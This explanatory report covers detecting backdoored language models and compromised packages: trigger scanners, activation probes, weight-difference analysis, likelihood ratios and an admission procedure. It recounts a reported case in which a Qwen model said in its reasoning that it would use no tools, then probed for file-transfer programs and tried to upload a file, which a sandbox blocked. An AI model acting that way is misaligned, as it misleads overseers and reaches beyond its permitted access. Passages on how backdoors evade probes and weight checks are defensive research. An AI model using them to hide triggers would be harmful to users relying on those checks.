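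Results are better for some image generators. *TokenScanner* (2026) examines LoRAs, small add-ons that adapt a larger model, by checking every token in the vocabulary as a possible trigger. It detected 96.55 per cent of backdoored add-ons, and the real trigger was among its top five candidates 99.4 per cent of the time. But it also flagged 10.95 per cent of clean add-ons. If, hypothetically, one add-on in 1,000 were backdoored, it would raise about 113 false alarms for every correct alert.

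### Reading a model's internal activations

While a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A defender can look for a pattern in these numbers that appears when a backdoor becomes active. The simplest tool is a linear probe. It takes the average activations for two contrasting sets of prompts and subtracts one from the other to get a direction, *d*. For a new prompt with activations *a*, the score is

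*d* · *a* = *d*₁*a*₁ + *d*₂*a*₂ + …

A high score means that the new prompt resembles the first set more than the second.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes earlier work in which probes detected that sleeper agents were about to misbehave. These probes ranked prompts that set off the backdoor above other prompts more than 99 per cent of the time. Some probes used general contrasting prompts that didn't contain the trigger, so the defender didn't need to know the trigger.

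This approach detects a backdoor only while it is in use, because the suspicious activations don't appear during testing unless a test prompt contains the trigger. A probe is therefore most useful on a live service, where it can check every request and stop a reply before it reaches the user. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cautions that the result may not hold for other model families, or for a backdoor trained to avoid a known probe.

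Researchers who can detect a backdoor may not be able to switch it off. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with one and eight billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features. Some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but they didn't necessarily control the switch in language. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to suppress the backdoors in 16 models by pushing their activations along a general probe direction, but this worked no better than pushing in random directions. A direction made with the actual trigger worked better, but a defender wouldn't normally have the trigger.

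### Comparing a model with its claimed parent

Many models on public hubs are adapted versions of well-known ones. If a model card names the original, a defender can download that from its publisher and subtract its weights from the suspect's:

change = weights of the suspect model − weights of the parent

If the model and its claimed parent are identical, every difference between their weights is zero. If only a few neurons differ, the defender knows where to look. Large differences everywhere may mean that the claimed parent is wrong, which is a reason for suspicion. Most adapted models are somewhere in between, with small changes to many weights.

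One way to make sense of those changes is to split them into simpler parts, using a technique called singular value decomposition. For each block of weights,

change = *σ*₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *σ*₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one pattern (*v*) in the block's input and adds one pattern (*u*) to its output, with strength *σ*. A defender examines the strongest parts first. Some tools show which tokens each output pattern makes more likely, and these tokens may point to the harmful reply.

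A narrow change isn't necessarily malicious, though. A company might train its model to give a fixed legal notice whenever a customer mentions a certain product, and this change could look very much like a backdoor in the weights. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) points out that earlier detectors don't seem to have been tested on harmless changes like this. Their published false-positive rates may therefore understate how often they wrongly flag models that companies have customised.

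*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a method that ranks every token in the vocabulary using a statistic calculated from the suspect model's weights, without running the model. In 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. The models were small by current standards, with a few hundred million parameters, and the result depended on the attacker not knowing about the method. When the researchers altered the attack to avoid detection, the method recovered the trigger in 0 of 16 cases.

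It is harder to tell what is unusual in a model without a parent model to compare it with. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) examined five clean models without a reference copy and labeled clean models "suspicious" because it found anomalies but no evidence of a harmful action.

AI agents may be better at this work than fixed formulas. Microsoft found that frontier agents could identify its neuron edits, and 송 reports that Anthropic's Claude Code found most of them. As with the weight statistic, an attacker who knows how the agents search may be able to hide the edits better.

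### Whether anyone has found a backdoored model in real use

There seems to be no confirmed public case of anyone using a model with a deliberate backdoor in its weights against real users. The poisoned chat templates on Hugging Face in November 2026 were real attacks, and some had triggers, but their hidden instructions were in readable text outside the weights. Microsoft had not seen its neuron-editing technique in real use (Kobie, 2026, *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*).

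The most prominent suspected case involves Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. On 26 October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that the model had tried to upload a file to an Alibaba Cloud address in Beijing during a security test. The task was to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads (Constantin, 2026, *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*). The model wrote in its reasoning that it would not use any tools, then checked which file-transfer programs the machine had and attempted the upload, which Cohere's sandbox blocked.

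This happened in fewer than one call in 100,000, so a test with 10,000 calls would have at most about a 10 per cent chance of including it. When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a normal rule. Cohere could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training.

The evidence for a backdoor is weak. The file contained only a short test string, and nobody has identified a trigger that reliably produces the upload. Researchers interviewed by TechCrunch think a leftover from training is more likely, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026). The security company Check Point replayed the incident 64 times for *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), and Wes (2026) reports in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* that the destinations varied. A backdoor built to send data to its maker would more likely use the same address each time.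 Franzen (2026) reports in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* that critics also noted that Cohere sells competing models. That is a reason to want independent tests, but it doesn't make Cohere's observation false.

The lack of confirmed cases is only modest evidence that backdoored models are rare. Scanners on public hubs mostly look for malicious code, few teams run the methods described here, and users have nothing to report until a backdoor is triggered.

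The possible harm is greatest when a model can run commands. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned training data or model files could make coding agents run malicious code. Limiting what such an agent can reach is more dependable than trying to prove its weights are clean. Cohere's sandbox stopped the upload to Beijing even though nobody knew why the model had attempted it.

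## Weighing several signs together

Few of the signs described so far are enough on their own to determine whether a model or package is harmful. Each one raises or lowers the probability that it is, and a short calculation shows by how much.

### How a sign changes the odds

Odds compare the number of harmful items with the number of harmless ones. If a registry has one harmful package for every 1,000 harmless ones, the odds that a random package is harmful are 1 to 1,000. A sign changes the odds by a factor called the likelihood ratio:

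odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = share of harmful items with the sign ÷ share of harmless items with the sign

For a scanner's alert, this ratio is the hit rate (the share of harmful items it catches) divided by the false-positive rate. A scanner that catches 90 per cent of harmful packages and flags 1 per cent of harmless ones has a ratio of 90, so its alert changes odds of 1 to 1,000 into 90 to 1,000, a probability of about 8 per cent.

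A ratio of 1 means the sign carries no information. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. None included a record of the full build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings used to produce the compressed file. Harmful models can't lack this record any more often, so its absence is no reason for suspicion.

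A clean result also has a ratio, the share of harmful items that pass divided by the share of harmless items that pass. The table gives both ratios for the detector that Montaruli and colleagues ran on 37 days of PyPI releases, calculated from their published counts.

| Target false-positive rate | Ratio for an alert | Ratio for a clean result |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 3.2 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.10 |
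| 1% | 98 | 0.17 |
| 0.1% | 480 | 0.57 |
| 0.05% | 930 | 0.64 |

A team that wants to confirm a suspicion should use a detector's strictest setting, where an alert is strong evidence of compromise but a clean result barely lowers the odds of it. A team that wants reassurance should use the loosest setting, where a clean result is strong evidence against compromise but an alert barely raises the odds.

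The score behind an alert also matters. The detector flagged 8,387 more releases at the 10 per cent setting than at the 1 per cent setting, and only 16 of them were malicious. That is 0.19 per cent, slightly below the 0.24 per cent for all releases. A release flagged at the 10 per cent setting but not at the 1 per cent setting is therefore no more suspicious than one picked at random.

### How often alerts are right on a real hub

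The odds before any check are harder to find. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) provides one of the few large counts for models. The researchers ran their tool, MalHug, for three months on a copy of Hugging Face at the Chinese financial company Ant Group. It searched models for risky functions, then traced whether, for example, a password read from the machine ended up in a network request. Researchers reviewed the results by hand.

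MalHug found 91 malicious models among 705,991, or about 1 in 7,760. The table applies two false-positive rates from Qin and colleagues' scanner tests to that collection, assuming that neither scanner misses a malicious model.

| Scanner | False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DITTO | 0.7% | 143 | 91 | about 4,940 | 1.8% |
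| PickleScan | 25.4% | 3.9 | 91 | about 179,300 | 0.05% |

With the same error rates, about 93 per cent of DITTO's alerts are correct on Qin and colleagues' benchmark, where 92 of 1,051 models are malicious.

The figure of 1.8 per cent is rough because many of the 705,991 repositories contained no pickle file, and a pickle scanner wouldn't raise false alerts about those. MalHug found 76 malicious models among about 362,600 pickle models, and at that rate roughly 3 per cent of DITTO's alerts would be correct.

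The count of 91 is also a minimum, and it ends in mid-2024. It includes some harmless demonstrations by researchers, but it leaves out anything that MalHug missed or didn't look for, such as poisoned chat templates. Even if the true number were ten times as high, only about 16 per cent of DITTO's alerts would be correct.

Stefan Axelsson described this problem for network security in 2000. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, expresses it as the number of analysts needed to check alerts. With 2.5 terabytes of incoming traffic a day and a false alert on 0.37 per cent of packets, an organisation would need about 37,000 analysts on every shift. Erbacher assumes that an analyst can check 12 alerts an hour. At that rate, DITTO's false alerts would take about 410 hours to check and PickleScan's about 15,000 hours, which is more than seven years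 of one person's work.

Erbacher also warns against judging a detector by its accuracy, the share of all items that it classifies correctly. A program that labelled every model harmless would have been 99.99 per cent accurate on MalHug's collection. Published "false alarm rates" can also mislead, because Erbacher found papers that used the term for several different quantities, including the share of attacks missed.

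These numbers matter most to someone who scans a whole hub. A team that downloads 200 models a year would get only one or two false alerts from DITTO. It should investigate every alert, even though each is probably wrong, because checking one takes minutes.

The content of an alert can also greatly change the odds that a model is malicious. Zhao and colleagues counted 3,775 uses of `getattr` in pickle models and found none that were malicious. They counted only 78 uses of six more dangerous functions, including `exec`, `eval` and `os.system`, in a collection with 76 malicious pickle models. One model can use several functions, so uses and models don't correspond one to one, but the numbers suggest that most of those 78 uses were malicious. Lambda layers in Keras models were in between, as MalHug found 72, and 15 models used one maliciously, or about one in five.

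### Why the ratios can't always be multiplied

If two signs are independent, a team can multiply their ratios. But signs often share a cause, and multiplying their ratios then counts the same evidence twice.

Suppose a model comes from a new account and has no signature. When Sigstore announced PyPI's attestations in late 2024, just over 5 per cent of the top 360 projects published them, so a missing attestation was almost no evidence of compromise. The invented figures below describe a future hub where established publishers usually sign.

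| | Of 100 harmful models | Of 10,000 harmless models | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| New account | 80 | 1,000 | 8 |
| No signature | 80 | 2,000 | 4 |
| Both | 76 | 950 | 8 |

In this example, 95 per cent of models from new accounts are unsigned, whether or not they are harmful. Once the team knows that the account is new, the missing signature adds no information. The true ratio for the two signs together is therefore 8, the same as for the new account alone. Multiplying this by the missing signature's ratio of 4 would give 32, which overstates the evidence.

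The correct method is to calculate the ratio for each further sign only among items that already have the earlier ones:

ratio for B, given A = share of harmful items with A that also have B ÷ share of harmless items with A that also have B

Qin and colleagues' first test contains a measured example. ModelScan wrongly flagged 21 harmless models, and PickleScan flagged all 21 as well. If both scanners caught every malicious file, their separate ratios would be about 24 and 3.9, which multiply to 94. But PickleScan's agreement ruled out none of ModelScan's mistakes, so the ratio for both alerts together was still 24. (The overlap is partly due to how the researchers chose the files. Hugging Face, which uses PickleScan, had already labelled those 21 "unsafe".)

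Reassuring results can also share a cause. LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishing after the March 2026 attack, in which the attackers used a stolen token. In the second attack, that October, the attacker controlled this release process, so the malicious version 1.107.0 almost certainly had the usual publisher and a valid attestation. A team that counted these as two separate reasons for trust would have been overconfident. Checks that examine different things, such as the publisher, the files and the program's behaviour, are more useful together than three scanners that search for the same function names.

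### The signs compared

The costs below are rough estimates for checking one item.

| Sign | What it detects | What it misses | Common harmless causes | Measured error rates | Cost | Works before anything runs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash differs from the saved one | A replaced file | A file that was bad from the start | Damaged download | Not needed, as the comparison is exact | Seconds | Yes |
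| Unknown publisher | Throwaway accounts | Stolen accounts | Most publishers are unverified | No | Minutes | Yes |
| Lookalike name | Imitations of known models | Malware with an original name | Adapted or converted models | Partly | Minutes | Yes |
| Missing or changed signature | Uploads outside the normal process | A hijacked release process | Few publishers sign, and some change keys | No | Minutes | Yes |
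| Pickle format | Files that could run code | Malicious scripts and templates | Older PyTorch models | Only how common the format is | Seconds | Yes |
| Scanner alert on a pickle file | Dangerous function calls | New tricks, altered weights | `getattr` in YOLO models | Yes, but they vary widely | Seconds | Yes, with most scanners |
| Odd template, script or extra bytes in a model | Hidden instructions and programs | Altered weights | Bug fixes, unusual designs | No | Minutes | Yes |
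| Odd package contents or release pattern | Many hijacked releases | Malicious code in an ordinary file | Build files, new maintainers | For malware detectors, but not for most single signs | Minutes | Yes |
| Crash, slowdown or new connection | Miners, backdoors, data theft | Malware that waits or works quickly | Bugs, update checks | A few sandbox tests | Hours | No |
| Lower evaluation score | Broad damage to answers | Backdoors, stolen passwords | Changed defaults, precision, scoring | Only for chance variation | Hours | No |
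| Backdoor scan result | Some triggers learned from poisoned examples | Edited neurons, triggers based on meaning | Company-specific training | Small tests only | Hours | No, because it runs the model |

The cheap checks are mostly the ones that work before anything runs, so it makes sense to do them first.

### An admission procedure

The promotion gate, a checkpoint that Tan and colleagues propose, first checks the file format and enforces safe loading. It then verifies any signatures and build records, and scans the files without running them. For high-risk items, it can also use observations from a monitored run. It records the reasons for each decision in a machine-readable form.

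The procedure below adds a waiting period, a comparison with the previous version and an evaluation.

1. Choose an exact version and save its hash. Wait a few days before accepting a new package release, unless it fixes a flaw that attackers are using.
2. Compare the publisher and signature with those of the last accepted version. For a new supplier, get the expected identity from the supplier's own website.
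3. List the files without loading them. Look for a pickle, Python code, a changed template, extra bytes or a new startup file.
4. Run a scanner. Treat a failed scan as an alert.
5. Install or load the item on an isolated machine with fake credentials, and compare its behaviour with the old version's.
6. Run the evaluation on the same machine and count the answers that changed in each direction.
7. Admit the item with only the file and network access it needs, and keep central logs.

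Step 7 comes from Tan and colleagues' deployment rules. It limits the damage from anything that the first six steps miss, including most backdoors.

Tan and colleagues have not yet tested the gate. They plan to try it on a package attack modelled on a real one against PyTorch, on MalHug's malicious models, and on models with backdoors. They would measure coverage as the share of attack steps that trigger at least one rule. A gate that blocked everything would score perfectly on coverage, so the other planned measurements, such as false positives on clean items and the number of exceptions people request, will matter at least as much.

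False alarms add up quickly when a single flag is enough for quarantine. If five independent checks each flag 5 per cent of harmless items, 23 per cent of harmless items will be quarantined. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work in which analysts had to inspect more than 4,000 false alerts a week, and warn that such workloads lead organisations to turn their tools off or make them too permissive. Most single signs should therefore lead to a closer look, not to quarantine.

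| Response | Signs that justify it |
|---|---|
| Block | A hash that is still wrong after a second download; a model card that impersonates another company; a program hidden after a model's last tensor; code that collects passwords; an attempt to use the fake credentials |
| Quarantine | A missing attestation from a project that always publishes one; an unexplained change of publisher; a new startup file; a scanner alert or failed scan; a new connection that nobody can explain |
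| Closer look | An unknown publisher; a pickle file; an edited template; a missing release tag; a slowdown; a lower evaluation score |

The right response also depends on the consequences of a mistake. Suppose an investigation takes two hours and would reliably reveal an attack, while cleaning up after stolen credentials takes 500 hours. The investigation is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 2 ÷ 500, or 0.4 per cent, so a team can reasonably quarantine an update even when it is very probably harmless.

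### An update with three signs

Suppose a team updates a package that prepares text for its language model. The new version adds a `.pth` startup file and comes from a different account than earlier releases. After the update, the model's score on 1,000 questions falls from 80 to 78 per cent.

The team first needs the probability that an update to an established package is malicious. In the company that Montaruli and colleagues studied, there were no attacks among 1,596 releases of 584 dependencies, which is compatible with any rate below about 1 in 530. The calculation below assumes a rate of 1 in 100,000. That figure and the others in the calculation are invented.

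| Evidence | Share of malicious updates | Share of harmless updates | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None yet | – | – | – | 1 to 100,000 |
| New startup file | 20% | 0.02% | 1,000 | 1 to 100 |
| Changed publisher, given the startup file | 50% | 10% | 5 | 1 to 20 |
| Score drop, given the other two | 5% | 5% | 1 | 1 to 20 |

The startup file provides most of the evidence because harmless updates rarely add one. Sottile (2019), in *Deprecate and remove pth files*, searched PyPI and found about 132 packages that used `.pth` features, when the registry held well over 100,000. The count is rough and omits one very common harmless type. In *Idea*, a thread about startup files on Python's developer forum, one participant checked an environment with many assorted packages and found two such files, from setuptools and the testing tool coverage. Another suggested that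 PyPI automatically quarantine a release that suddenly adds one.

Other participants in *Idea* objected that attackers can read any public list of warning signs and avoid them. If only 2 per cent of malicious updates added a startup file, the ratio would fall from 1,000 to 100. Finding one would still be good evidence, because harmless packages would add them no more often than before, but its absence would be even less reassuring.

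The changed publisher would be much stronger evidence on its own than it is alongside a new startup file. If half of malicious updates and 1 in 200 harmless ones had a new publisher, the ratio would be 100. Multiplying the odds by 100 here would give a 50 per cent chance of an attack. But a new maintainer often reorganises a package, which can explain both the new account and the startup file. The table therefore assumes that one in ten harmless updates with a new startup file also has a new publisher.

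The score drop is the easiest sign to misread. With 40 losses and 20 gains, as in the earlier example, chance would produce such a drop only about once in 150 comparisons. But a harmless change in tokens or settings could also produce it, so it would be a mistake to multiply the odds of an attack by 150, which would raise the probability from 5 to 88 per cent. The drop may be worth fixing, but it is weak evidence of theft.

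At odds of 1 to 20, the chance of an attack is about 5 per cent, more than ten times the 0.4 per cent threshold. The team should quarantine the update and keep using the old version.

The team should also ask where the evaluation ran. To measure the score, someone had to install the update and start Python, which would have run any code in the startup file. On an isolated machine with fake credentials, that does little harm. If the machine held real passwords, the team should disconnect it, preserve the evidence and prepare to replace the passwords. Following steps 2 and 3 of the procedure would have revealed the new account and the startup file before installation.

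The next step is to read the startup file. An installable package is normally a ZIP archive, so the team can unpack it without installing it. A startup file that only adds a folder to Python's search path is probably harmless. The malicious one in LiteLLM 1.82.8 was 34,628 bytes long (Schneier, 2026, *Python Supply-Chain Compromise*), far larger than a legitimate startup file normally needs to be. The team should also look for files ending in `.start`, because *PEP 829* (Warsaw, 2026) proposes moving startup code into them over three years.

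If the file decodes hidden text and runs it, or if the isolated machine tries to contact an unknown server, the team should block the update and report it to PyPI. If the code is readable and does what the release notes describe, the team still needs to confirm the new publisher with the old maintainer through a channel that doesn't depend on the project's accounts. Once the team has confirmed both explanations, it can compare the tokens saved before and after the update to find out why the score fell.
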